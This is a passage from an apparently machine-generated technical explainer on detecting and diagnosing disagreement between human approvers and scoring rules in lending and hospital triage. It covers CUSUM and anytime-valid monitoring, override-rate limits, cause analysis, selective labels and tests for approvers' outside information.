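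Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem. The lender starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each month by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that month's overrides are if the true rate is 10.5% than if it is 9%. A month with 105 overrides multiplies the score by about 3.7, and one with 90 multiplies it by 0.29. If the true rate stays at 9%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the lender keeps checking. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that an alarm threshold of 1/α limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α.

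The simplest version is slow because that guarantee is so strong. In the six-month example, the score after month 6 is about 13, still short of 20, because the first two months pulled it down. After a full year of ordinary months, the score would take about 14 months at 10.5% to recover and reach 20. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) similarly finds that the delay is longer when the change comes later.

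Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, fix this by starting a new score every month and adding the scores together. The delay then no longer depends on how long the quiet period lasted, but the guarantee is weaker. A threshold of 20 means only that false alarms are at least 20 months apart on average. A lender could easily confuse this with the 5% lifetime guarantee, since both use a threshold of 20. If the new scores are given starting weights that add up to no more than one, the lifetime guarantee still holds and the delay grows only slowly with time.

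The CUSUM is probably enough for monthly monitoring, because its false-alarm frequency already accounts for repeated checks. Anytime-valid tests are more useful when a false alarm would have serious consequences, for example when the lender has promised to suspend the rule after any alarm.

Simulations can also separate a change in how many cases have an outcome from a change in which cases have it. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, tested this on US mortgages from Freddie Mac, with models that predict which borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, but the model may still rank them well. Xu simulated what would happen if the link between scores and early repayment never changed. For a model retrained every year, the simulations reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in AUC in 2004–2015 and 70% in 2016–2025, though both estimates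 have wide intervals. Most of the movement in AUC could therefore have occurred without any change in that link.

Xu's tests also gave different results for the later period. The test for a change in the overall number first raised an alarm in January 2018, while the test for whether the link had weakened past a fixed limit never raised one. A third test, for any change in the link, raised an alarm in April 2018 for a model that nobody had retrained since 2015. A lender could apply the same methods to approvals, but it should first decide whether it wants to detect any change or only one above a set size.

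### Disagreement among models

Approvers' decisions can be slow or expensive to collect, so some researchers monitor models without them. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M, for disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring. It has three steps:

1. The developers train the model so that its final layer supplies a range of plausible predictions for each case, as well as a main one.
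2. On familiar cases left out of training, they draw many alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main predictions. Repeating this on many samples shows what is normal.
3. They do the same for each batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above, say, the 90th percentile of the normal range.

The researchers tested D3M on a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed nearly as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more patients outside that range, its performance fell and D3M detected the change. The method was unreliable on small samples. With batches of 50 heart-disease patients, it detected a known deterioration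 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. With batches of 20, the average was 25%.

D3M measures how uncertain a model is about new cases, not whether people disagree with it. If officers learn of a new fraud scheme and start rejecting applications that look ordinary, overrides will rise but D3M will probably not raise an alarm, because the applications still resemble the old ones. If a new kind of applicant arrives and the officers defer to the score, D3M may raise an alarm while the override rate stays flat. D3M also can't detect a badly chosen cut-off or filter, since it examines only the model. The lender can best use it as an early warning that some files need blind review.

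### The 10% guideline

The unwritten 10% override limit for US lenders dates from at least 1999. Compliance Action (1999), the newsletter that first published BankersOnline's answer about the limit, warned against treating it as safe because examiners could change it at any time. It suggested an audit by branch and loan officer once overrides reach 5% or even less, and said that a lender above 10% isn't really following its scoring system.

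A fixed limit can catch disagreement that has been high from the start, which a control chart can miss. If approvers have overridden 30% of recommendations since the rule began, a chart with a 30% baseline won't flag that rate, but the rate will exceed a 10% limit every month. A fixed limit also doesn't rise with the override rate, as a baseline can if someone keeps updating it.

No single limit suits every lender because, even with an agreed denominator, the effect of a limit depends on application volume. At 100 applications a month, a lender with a true disagreement rate of 9% would exceed a 10% limit by chance in about 29% of months. At 1,000 applications it would do so in about 12% of months, and at 10,000 almost never. With a 5% limit, it would have to conduct an audit nearly every month at any of these volumes.

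The right limit also depends on how hard the cases are and how serious the ranking rule's errors would be. An override rate of 8% deserves attention at a lender with clear policies, where officers reviewing blind differ on only 2% of files. At a lender where they differ on 14%, the same 8% may reflect ordinary differences of judgment, reduced by deference to the score. In a hospital, even 2% may be far too high if the overrides involve emergency patients whom the ranking rule would have sent home. A fixed limit can still serve as a prompt to look at the files, but exceeding it is weak evidence that the rule is at fault.

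### A trigger with four conditions

A better trigger obliges the lender to reassess its rule when disagreement meets four conditions:

1. It is above the human baseline. In a blind review, the rule disagrees with approvers more than they disagree with one another, by more than chance would explain.
2. It lasts. The CUSUM has raised an alarm, or two successive blind reviews have found the same gap.
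3. It is large enough to matter in cost or harm.
4. It is concentrated in one direction or in one type of case.

The lender can save money by running the CUSUM all the time and usually waiting for an alarm before ordering a blind review. The CUSUM uses records the lender already has, while a blind review takes several officers and probably several hundred files. The lender should also hold an occasional blind review without an alarm, in case the rule has been poor from the start.

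Statistical significance alone doesn't show that a change matters, because with enough cases even a trivial change will be significant. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitoring method with a tolerance margin. It raises an alarm only if the lowest plausible current error rate exceeds the highest plausible baseline by more than the margin. If the lender's highest plausible baseline is 9.5% and its margin is 1.5 points, the lowest plausible current rate has to be above 11%.

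The lender can set the margin by comparing the cost of a reassessment with the cost of the wrong decisions it might prevent. A rise in the override rate from 9% to 10.5% means 180 more overrides a year. If a wrong decision costs the lender about $600 and a reassessment costs $30,000, the reassessment pays for itself within a year if it prevents 50 wrong decisions, or 28% of the extra overrides. This estimate leaves out the harm to applicants, which could justify a smaller margin.

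Checking whether overrides are concentrated in one group helps to distinguish a fault in the rule from general inconsistency. Suppose monthly overrides rise from 18 to 30 among self-employed applicants but only from 72 to 75 among everyone else. Self-employed applicants then account for 12 of the 15 additional overrides, so the lender can start by reviewing that group.

Some test cases show where the trigger works and where it fails:

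| Situation | Above human baseline | Lasts | Matters | Concentrated | Reassess the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% for one month, then 9% again | Not yet known | No | No | Not yet known | No |
| 10.5% for months, mostly from self-employed applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new approver is much stricter than the others | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, review the approver |
| A data fault makes many scores nearly random | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, which is wrong |

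The data fault produces overrides in both directions and among all kinds of applicants, so requiring overrides to be concentrated in one direction or group would block a reassessment the lender badly needs. The lender should therefore waive that condition when the rise in the override rate is very large, for instance when the rate is above its upper control limit two months in a row.

The trigger can also be met because approvers share a mistake, as in the earlier example of the flawless rule. It should therefore require only that someone reassess the rule, because changing the rule automatically could replace a good rule with one that copies the approvers' errors.

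### When one case is enough, and when fewer overrides are a bad sign

Some errors are serious enough to justify a review before any trend appears. Suppose a hospital's ranking rule puts a patient with clear signs of a heart attack at the bottom of the queue, and a nurse notices and overrides it. Among 1,000 patients, that override raises the override rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is too small a change to see on a chart. The hospital should still review the rule that day, because the same fault may affect patients whose misplacement nobody notices. An organisation can list such errors in advance, including any recommendation that would break the law or endanger someone's life. One case doesn't prove that the whole ranking is poor, so the review should begin by finding the cause of the error and looking for other cases of it.

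A falling override rate also deserves attention. If the lender's rate drops from 9% to 5%, the rule may have improved or the applications may have become easier. But the approvers may also have stopped reading the files, or a new requirement to justify each override in writing may have discouraged them from overriding. An upper limit on the override rate can't detect an approver who accepts every recommendation unread, because that approver's rate is zero.

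A second CUSUM can detect falls in overrides. With the same settings, running both produces a false alarm about every 18 years instead of every 37. If the second CUSUM raises an alarm, the lender can use files with planted errors to help find the reason. Suppose approvers used to overturn 22 of 50 planted errors and now overturn only 10. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance and suggests inattention or reluctance to override. If they still overturn about 22, the fall in overrides more likely comes from a better rule or easier cases.

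## Finding the cause of the disagreement

Once the lender knows that the disagreement is lasting, it has to find the cause. Each likely cause tends to leave its own pattern in the records, although several causes can operate together and some patterns overlap.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Confirming check |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Overrides jump on a particular date or for one data source | Recalculate the inputs and scores for a sample of files |
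| Misplaced cut-off | Overrides bunch on one side of the cut-off | Recount the overrides at other cut-offs |
| Changed mix of cases | The total rises but the rate for each type of case does not | Apply the old rates to the new mix |
| Information the rule lacks | Overrides occur at all scores and cite similar facts | Hide the extra information from some approvers |
| Wrong goal | Approvers accept the risk estimate but not the recommendation | Ask about risk and approval separately |
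| Approvers' standards have moved | Disagreement rises although applications look the same | Re-rate a fixed set of old files |
| Bias or private incentives | Similar applicants get different overrides, or overrides follow bonus dates | Compare matched files across groups and approvers |

It makes sense to start with checks that need only existing records, and to ask officers to review files again only if the cause is still unclear.

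### Errors in the data

At the child-maltreatment hotline that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, live database queries wrongly returned zero for some of the risk model's inputs. Most of the scores that workers saw were still equal or close to the correct ones, so the fault would have been hard to detect from the scores alone. Recalculating the inputs later and comparing them with the values the model had used at the time showed which ones were wrong.

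Some of the mismatches were harmless. Information about the adults in a case changes as the case develops, and the file may later name a different perpetrator. A lender that repeats this check should therefore use the data as they stood on the day of the decision, or ordinary updates will look like errors.

Missing values can be as damaging as wrong ones. The FDIC gives the example of a card issuer that does not report credit limits. A scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance in place of the limit. Someone who owes $1,800 on a card with a $10,000 limit is using 18% of it, but if that person's highest balance was $2,000, the model would calculate 90% and lower the score. An officer who sees the card statement could then make a low-side override even though she agrees with the rule and disputes only the data used to apply it.

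The lender can look for such faults by counting the zeros and blanks in each input every week and recalculating the scores of about 50 overridden files. It should also check the decision records. Customers sometimes turn down approved loans, and a system that records these cases as rejections will overcount high-side overrides. If 10 of the lender's 50 high-side overrides were of this kind, the true high-side rate would be 20%, not 25%.

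### Override rates by score band

If the data are sound, the next step is to plot the override rate against the score. Suppose the lender's cut-off is 650. Its 1,000 files could contain 90 overrides in very different places:

| Score | Files | Close calls | Cut-off too low | Missing information or wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 or more | 100 | 5 (5%) | 3 (3%) | 27 (27%) |
| 650–699 | 100 | 45 (45%) | 76 (76%) | 23 (23%) |
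| 600–649 | 150 | 33 (22%) | 5 (3%) | 9 (6%) |
| Below 600 | 650 | 7 (1%) | 6 (1%) | 31 (5%) |

Overrides that cluster on both sides of the cut-off usually reflect close calls, which would occur wherever the cut-off was set. A misplaced cut-off is more likely when the overrides cluster on one side. In the "cut-off too low" column, for example, officers reject 76% of the applicants just above the cut-off and approve almost nobody below it, as if their own cut-off were close to 700.

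The lender can test this by recounting the overrides at other cut-offs while keeping the officers' decisions the same. With a cut-off of 700, the 76 rejections at 650–699 would no longer be overrides, but the 24 approvals in that band would be, so the total would fall from 90 to 38. In the last column, the same change would remove 23 overrides and create 77, raising the total to 144. Officers in that column reject high scorers about as often as borderline ones, so they must be responding to something other than the score.

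When officers defer to the recommendation, their decisions can hide a misplaced cut-off. In the OCC's example table, approvals drop sharply at 650. Officers may agree with that cut-off, or they may mostly follow the recommendation on close calls. Files that officers reviewed blind give a better estimate of where they would set the cut-off themselves.

### Type of case and individual approvers

Splitting overrides by type of case shows whether a rise comes from a change in who applies. Suppose that 100 of the lender's 1,000 applicants are usually self-employed, and that overrides then rise from 90 to 105:

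| | Usual month | More self-employed applicants | More overrides of self-employed applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 18 of 100 (18%) | 45 of 250 (18%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 72 of 900 (8%) | 60 of 750 (8%) | 75 of 900 (8.3%) |
| Total | 90 (9%) | 105 (10.5%) | 105 (10.5%) |

To tell these apart, the lender applies the usual rates to the new mix. With 250 self-employed applicants, it should expect 250 × 18% + 750 × 8% = 105 overrides, so the mix accounts for the whole rise. In the last column, the mix hasn't changed, so the expected number is still 90, which leaves 15 overrides to explain.

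A changed mix doesn't clear the rule, though. Officers already disagreed with it about 18% of self-employed applicants, and that disagreement now affects more people. The FDIC warns that a model built for one population may not perform as expected on another. It mentions the population stability index as one way to compare current applicants with the sample on which developers built the model. The index adds up the following quantity over all groups, which are usually score bands:

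(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

When the self-employed share of applicants rises from 10% to 25%, the population stability index is about 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.1 to 0.25 indicate a moderate shift. The index measures only how much the applicant population has changed, not how well the rule handles the new applicants.

Splitting the data can also reveal disagreement that the total hides. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a drop in the quality of an AI product's answers on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any of the three sampling rates tested, while one that tracked each topic separately detected it at all three.

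Overrides may also come mainly from one person, like the officer in the earlier example who made 22 of the 50 high-side overrides. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* suggests asking whether such an officer understands the scores, has noticed the model deteriorating, or is using information that the model lacks. The officer may also receive harder files. Comparing officers within the same score band and applicant type removes part of the difference in difficulty, and assigning files at random removes it on average.

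If all approvers override more often just after a new scoring system is introduced, they may be unfamiliar with it. The FDIC accepts a temporary increase while staff gain confidence in a new system. That explanation becomes less plausible if the override rate hasn't begun to fall after several months.

### Reason codes

Many lenders make officers choose a code for each override. Suppose that the 50 high-side overrides have these codes:

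| Reason | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Officer could not verify income | 21 |
| Policy on recent bankruptcies | 12 |
| Debts missing from the credit report | 6 |
| Other | 11 |

The 12 bankruptcy cases probably reflect an instruction that nobody has built into the rule. The 21 income cases suggest that the rule accepts whatever income the applicant states, and the six cases with missing debts suggest that the officer had information the rule did not. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) notes that high-side overrides generally occur when derogatory information about an applicant comes to light, so codes like these are unsurprising.

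The 11 cases coded "other" are less useful. FICO advises lenders to eliminate vague codes, and the OCC's *Fair Lending* handbook lists frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as a sign of broad discretion that staff might use to discriminate. It also tells examiners to be sceptical of a "gut feeling" unless the officer can name a specific fact about the applicant's creditworthiness that prompted it.

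Even precise codes record only the reasons officers give. An officer may pick the code that requires the least paperwork, or look for a respectable reason after deciding. To check the codes, a second person can read 30 of the files and assign reasons without seeing the officers' choices. If the two sets of reasons match in only half the files, the lender shouldn't rely on the codes to choose a cause. The lender should also keep the original codes because, as the FDIC points out, dropping or changing them later can distort the record.

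### Modelling approvers' decisions

A statistical model of the approvers can pick up influences that they don't report or don't notice. The usual choice is logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of approval, that is, the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection. The lender fits it to all the files, not only the overrides, and starts with the score and one other feature. The result might be:

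log-odds of approval = 0.03 × (score − 650) − 0.9 × (1 if self-employed, otherwise 0)

If officers responded only to the score, the second coefficient would be close to zero. Here it is −0.9. Dividing it by 0.03 gives −30 points of score, so officers treat a self-employed applicant like an employee who scores 30 points lower. At a score of 700, they would approve about 82% of employees and 65% of the self-employed.

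If the score already includes employment status, officers give it more weight than the rule does. If it doesn't, officers may be using information that the rule lacks. Employment status could also be a proxy for something else, such as irregular income, so the lender should add related features and see whether the coefficient shrinks. The lender should also include the rule's recommendation, since officers who defer to it will approve more applicants just above the cut-off than the score alone would predict.

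One month has only 190 approvals, too few to estimate the effects of dozens of features, so a year's data would be better. The lender should then test the model on later files. If the extra features predict officers' decisions no better than the score alone, the remaining disagreement comes from inconsistency or something that nobody recorded, such as what an applicant said by phone.

An experiment can test whether officers disagree with the rule because they see information it doesn't use. The lender gives the same files to two groups of officers and hides the score from both. One group sees the whole file, including notes of telephone calls, and the other sees only the rule's inputs. If the first group disagrees with the rule on 15% of files and the second on 8%, the extra information probably accounts for much of the gap, since removing information would normally make officers less consistent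 and increase disagreement.

### A rule aimed at the wrong goal

Officers may accept a rule's estimate of risk and still reject its recommendation. FICO scores, for example, rank people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent within 24 months, but the FDIC says credit scores are generally poor at predicting how much a lender will lose. If a borrower has a 3% chance of default and the lender would recover nothing, the expected loss is $60 on a $2,000 loan and $1,200 on a $40,000 loan. A rule based only on the chance of default treats the two loans alike, but an officer who worries about the size of the loss may reject the larger one.

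The same difference arises at the child-maltreatment hotline. The tool's score reflects the chance that a child will be the subject of another report or be placed outside the home. Workers deciding whether to investigate must also consider what the caller said, whether there was a recent investigation, and what resources are available. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore distinguish trust in the score from adherence to it, since a worker can trust the score and still have good reason not to follow it.

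A lender can check whether its loan officers disagree with the ranking rule because they are pursuing a different goal. For each file, it can ask them how likely the applicant is to default and whether to approve the loan. If their risk estimates follow the rule's order but their approvals don't, they are pursuing a different goal. If their risk estimates differ too, missing information or different weights are more likely explanations.

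### Bias and private incentives

The OCC's fair-lending examiners first compare override rates for applicants from a legally protected group and a comparison group. They then look at individual files. For low-side overrides, they find the weakest comparison-group applicants the bank approved, and look for protected-group applicants it didn't approve who were at least as qualified. If the reason for the override would also have applied to those applicants, the bank has to explain the difference. The OCC can accept a bank's explanation that these were close calls when applicants have different strengths and weaknesses, but not when officers count those strengths selectively.

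Some favouritism never appears as an override. When an officer helps one applicant document extra income before scoring but doesn't help another, the officer has changed the recommendation. To look for this, examiners compare 50 rejected applicants from the protected group who scored just below the cut-off with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it. They check whether staff described the two groups' qualifications the same way and offered both the same help.

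Pay can also influence overrides. The OCC's *Retail Lending* handbook treats a focus on loan production at the expense of loan quality as a red flag. If officers earn a monthly bonus for loan volume, the lender can check when their low-side overrides occur. If 40 overrides were spread evenly over a month of 20 working days, about 10 would fall in the last five days. If 22 do, the bonus is a plausible cause, but weaker applicants may also apply at the end of the month. The lender can check this by looking at officers who earn no bonus, since the same rise among them would suggest that the applicants are the cause.

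### Re-rating old files

Higher disagreement could mean that officers have changed their standards or that the rule works less well on the new applications. To distinguish between these explanations, officers can review a fixed set of old files again.

Suppose officers reviewed 200 files blind last year and disagreed with the rule on 24 (12%). This year the same officers review 200 new files blind and disagree on 36 (18%). The lender then mixes last year's files into their work, hiding the scores, the earlier decisions and what happened to the loans. It compares their new decisions on these files with the rule's original recommendations.

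| Explanation | Old files, last year | New files, this year | Old files, this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers have changed | 24 | 36 | 37 |
| Cases have changed | 24 | 36 | 25 |

The old files and the rule's recommendations have not changed, so a lasting rise in disagreement on those files must come from the officers. A result of about 30 would suggest that officers and cases each account for half of the increase.

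Some decisions will change by chance. Disagreements could reach 37 if officers newly disagreed with the rule on 21 old files and newly agreed with it on 8. McNemar's test on those 29 files gives (21 − 8)² / 29, or 5.8, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

The officers may have changed their judgments for good reason. For example, they may now reject last year's applicants from a certain industry because they have since learned that it is in trouble. Staff turnover could also explain the rise in disagreement. If the lender has revised the rule in the meantime, it should also run both versions on the old files to measure the effect of the revision.

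One re-rated case per person is far too few to show that an individual has changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would reappear. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by 0.44 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual ratings varied so much that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to be good evidence of a real change. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence of inconsistency than of a shared drift.

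Zhang and colleagues also tuned an LLM evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to select new ideas. They report that its apparent gains disappeared after they corrected for the change in people's standards. But the correction depends on ratings of that single repeated idea and is uncertain by about half a point either way, so it could have hidden a small real improvement.

An LLM judge can change too, because the provider may update the underlying model without notice. To detect this, Li's method uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs that people labelled before monitoring began. The current judge re-scores these outputs at regular intervals. Product changes can't affect them, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

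Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another as the judge. In the main configuration, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When the judge received a stricter prompt instead, the method's explanation was right in 110 of 120 runs. But the method attributes the change to the judge whenever the alarms for judge and product occur close together, so it could miss a real fall in quality that coincides with an update. The human labels can also go out of date, so it is worth having people re-label part of the anchor set from time to time.

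### Criteria drift

People's standards can change within a single grading session. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggests criteria for grading LLM outputs and builds automated checks from those criteria. The practitioners judged how well an LLM had extracted the names of people, organisations and other entities from tweets.

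Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant deliberately gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

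The study is small and used one main task, so it can't show how common criteria drift is. But it identifies a problem for anyone who compares an LLM judge with human grades, because early and late grades may reflect different standards. A simple check is to have people regrade their first 20 and last 20 outputs at the end of the session. If they change six of the first 20 grades but only one of the last 20, the early grades are a poor test of the judge.

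*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool called Attune. The paper argues that people who discover criteria by reading outputs also need to compare outputs that deserve different scores and work out rules that cover every case, including those that didn't prompt a new criterion.

Rewriting the judge's instructions to match people's revised standards may not remove the disagreement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this in an extreme form.

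For that 2026 paper, researchers took 1,000 conversations about health and reversed the meaning of the grading criteria, leaving the conversations and responses unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time, but verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of the pairs involving the model Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA. Another language model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been imperfect. Even so, the rates are low enough that a team should test whether its judge responds to new instructions before blaming the human approvers for the disagreement.

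### Patterns with two explanations

None of these checks can show whose decisions were better. Suppose the lender finds that its officers effectively deduct 30 points from self-employed applicants at every score, and did the same last year. The officers may have learned that local small businesses often fail, or they may wrongly distrust self-employment income. The score bands, the regression and the re-rated files would look the same either way.

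The FDIC makes a similar point about checking a model against a benchmark, which is a second source of predictions. The two may differ because the benchmark uses different data or methods, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. Approvers are one such benchmark. To find out whether their 30-point deduction is justified, the lender needs evidence about how well self-employed borrowers repay.

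## Testing whether the approvers or the rule were right

The lender could check its officers' 30-point deduction against repayment records. If self-employed borrowers who scored 700 default about as often as employees who scored 670, the deduction looks right. But only approved applicants have repayment records. If officers turn down the weakest self-employed applicants who score 700, those they approve will repay better than the whole group would have, and a correct deduction will look too harsh.

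The selective labels problem is that outcomes exist only for cases that received a certain decision. For example, a rejected applicant can't default on the loan, and a defendant in jail can't miss a court date.

### What the records leave out

Suppose that 12 of the 190 applicants whom the officers approved in the original month later default. For a fair comparison, the rule should also approve 190, since either side could lower its default rate just by approving fewer people. The rule's top 190 include 145 applicants whom the officers approved and 45 whom they rejected. The officers' other 45 approvals went to applicants ranked below the top 190.

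| Who would approve them | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and rule | 145 | 7 |
| Officers only | 45 | 5 |
| Rule only | 45 | Unknown |

The officers chose better than the rule if more than 5 of the last 45 would have defaulted. The records can't show how many would have. The rule's default rate could be anywhere from 3.7%, if none would have defaulted, to 27.4%, if all would have. The officers' rate of 6.3% is within that range.

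Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) had the same difficulty in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studies judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. By assuming the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, they could only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%.

Comparing the 40 low-side overrides with the 150 applicants whom both sides approved doesn't show whether the officers or the rule were right. The low-side borrowers will probably default more often because they had lower scores, but that doesn't make them worse choices than the people whose places they took. The lender also can't assume that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same score. That would be true only if the officers knew nothing useful beyond the score, which is what the lender is trying to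 find out.

### Approving some rejected applicants at random

The most direct way to test who was right is to lend to a random share of the applicants whom the rule recommends and officers reject. Officers record their decisions first, and then a lottery determines which of these applicants get loans. The choice has to be random because officers would otherwise pick the applicants they had the fewest doubts about.

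In a year, the lender would have about 540 applicants in the "rule only" group and 540 in the "officers only" group. Suppose it approves one in five of the first group, and 18 of these 108 borrowers default (16.7%). In the second group, 60 of 540 default (11.1%). The officers seem to have chosen better, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 13 percentage points. With the same default rates, approving half of the first group would narrow the interval to about 0.4 to 11 points, just enough to favour the officers.

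The lender has to wait until the loans are repaid or default and bear the extra losses, and some borrowers will end up with debts they can't repay. It could limit the lottery to small loans and to applicants near the cut-off, but the results would then apply only to such cases. A hospital could not reasonably send home a random share of the patients its doctors wanted to admit.

### Comparing strict and lenient approvers

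If a rota assigns files to officers more or less at random, differences in strictness can do some of the lottery's work. Suppose that a strict and a lenient officer each receive 100 files that the rule recommends. The strict officer approves 60, of whom 3 default, and the lenient one approves 90, of whom 9 default. Since the two sets of files are alike on average, the lenient officer's 30 additional approvals account for 6 additional defaults, a rate of 20%. That is an estimate of how most of the strict officer's rejected applicants would have done. (A real comparison would need many more files.)

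This calculation assumes that the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did. If the two officers disagree about who is risky, some of the 6 additional defaults could have occurred because they chose different people.

With more officers, the lender can drop that assumption and extend the trend to an imaginary officer who approves everyone. Suppose three officers approve 75%, 85% and 95% of the applicants the rule recommends, and 4%, 5% and 6% of their borrowers default. A straight line through these points reaches 6.5% at full approval, so 6.5 of every 100 applicants would default. The officer who approves 75% has 3 of those defaults among her borrowers, which leaves 3.5 among the 25 applicants she rejects. That is a rate of 14%, so the applicants she rejects are much riskier than those she approves.

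The lender can repeat the calculation at different cut-offs to estimate the rule's default rate at any level of strictness. It can then compare each officer's default rate with the rule's at the same approval rate. An officer who follows the rule's order but uses a different cut-off will match the rule's default rate, so any gap must come from approving different people.

The estimate is most reliable when some officers already approve nearly everyone, because the line then doesn't have to extend far. It also depends on files being assigned to officers at random. If senior officers get the hardest files, they will look stricter and less successful than they are. Comparing the average scores of the files each officer received would show some differences in difficulty, but not those that the score doesn't measure.

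### A test for outside information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) addresses the narrower question of whether people's decisions contain information about the outcome that the rule's inputs don't. The test starts by assuming that, once the inputs are known, the decision adds no information about the outcome. This assumption is written Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the person's decision and X is the inputs.

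The test has five steps:

1. Find pairs of cases with the same inputs, or inputs as similar as possible.
2. Count the mistakes that people made on these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin and, if it lands heads, swap the two decisions. Count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000.
5. Calculate the share of these swapped versions that have fewer mistakes than the real decisions, counting ties as half. This share is approximately the p-value.

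If the approvers know only what the inputs show, they have no better reason to admit one of two patients with identical inputs than the other, so swapping the two decisions won't make them worse on average. If the approvers know more than the inputs show, swapping will usually add mistakes.

For yes-or-no decisions, most pairs don't affect the result. Swapping the decisions matters only when the two cases differ in both decision and outcome. The swap then turns two correct decisions into two wrong ones, or the reverse. This adds or removes one needless admission and one missed emergency, so the result hardly depends on which mistake is worse.

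Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency physicians decided whom to admit. The standard Glasgow-Blatchford score rates such patients from 0 to 23 using nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as justified if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as a mistake if the patient died or had to return within 30 days.

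| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | At-risk patients admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the physicians chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A cut-off of 1 would result in more correct decisions than the physicians made. It would wrongly send home roughly 15 more patients but avoid about 190 unnecessary admissions. A cut-off of 7 has the highest accuracy, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients at risk, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing the cut-off.

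Yet the physicians clearly knew things that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions within a pair would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2 (p < 0.001). With only 100 pairs, the numbers were 5 and 1 (p = 0.061), so a lender with few matching cases could easily miss its approvers' expertise.

### What a positive result means

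A positive result shows that no model using only the same inputs could capture everything the approvers know. One possible example from the hospital study is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse but aren't included in the score.

Passing the test doesn't show that the approvers decide better than the rule. The physicians passed it while making fewer correct decisions than a simple cut-off. People can have useful information and still waste it through inconsistency or excessive caution. Alur and colleagues cite research finding that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after a university football team lost unexpectedly.

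The p-value is also a poor guide to how much the information improves the physicians' decisions. Randomly swapping decisions within the 1,000 pairs would add about 40 mistakes among the 2,000 patients, so by that measure the physicians' extra knowledge raised their accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

There are other ways to misread the result:

- The decision may affect the outcome. A patient usually has to be in hospital to receive urgent treatment there, so admission could help produce the outcome that justifies it. In these hospitals a separate specialist usually decided on treatment, which reduces the problem.
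- The pairs may not match exactly, in which case the approvers may simply have noticed a difference in the inputs. If a mismatch could tilt the odds of each swap from 50% to 50.1%, the guaranteed limit on false positives with 100 pairs rises from about 5% to 15%. Close matches are also hard to find when a rule has dozens of inputs.
- The lender might match applicants on the score alone. A positive result could then mean that officers make better use of the same inputs, which is a different fault in the rule from a missing input.

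The test needs an outcome for both cases in a pair, so the lender can't use it on ordinary approvals and rejections. If an officer approves one of two identical applicants and rejects the other, nobody learns whether the rejected applicant would have repaid. The lender could run the test on applicants approved by lottery, or have officers grade the risk of each loan they approve and swap those grades.

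*Discretion in the Loop*, a paper on college advising, adapts the test to decisions meant to change the outcome. It checks whether advisers' actions are related to students' later results after accounting for administrative data. Such a relationship is necessary to show that advisers choose the right students to help, but it isn't sufficient, because help that works equally well for everyone would also produce one.

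### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

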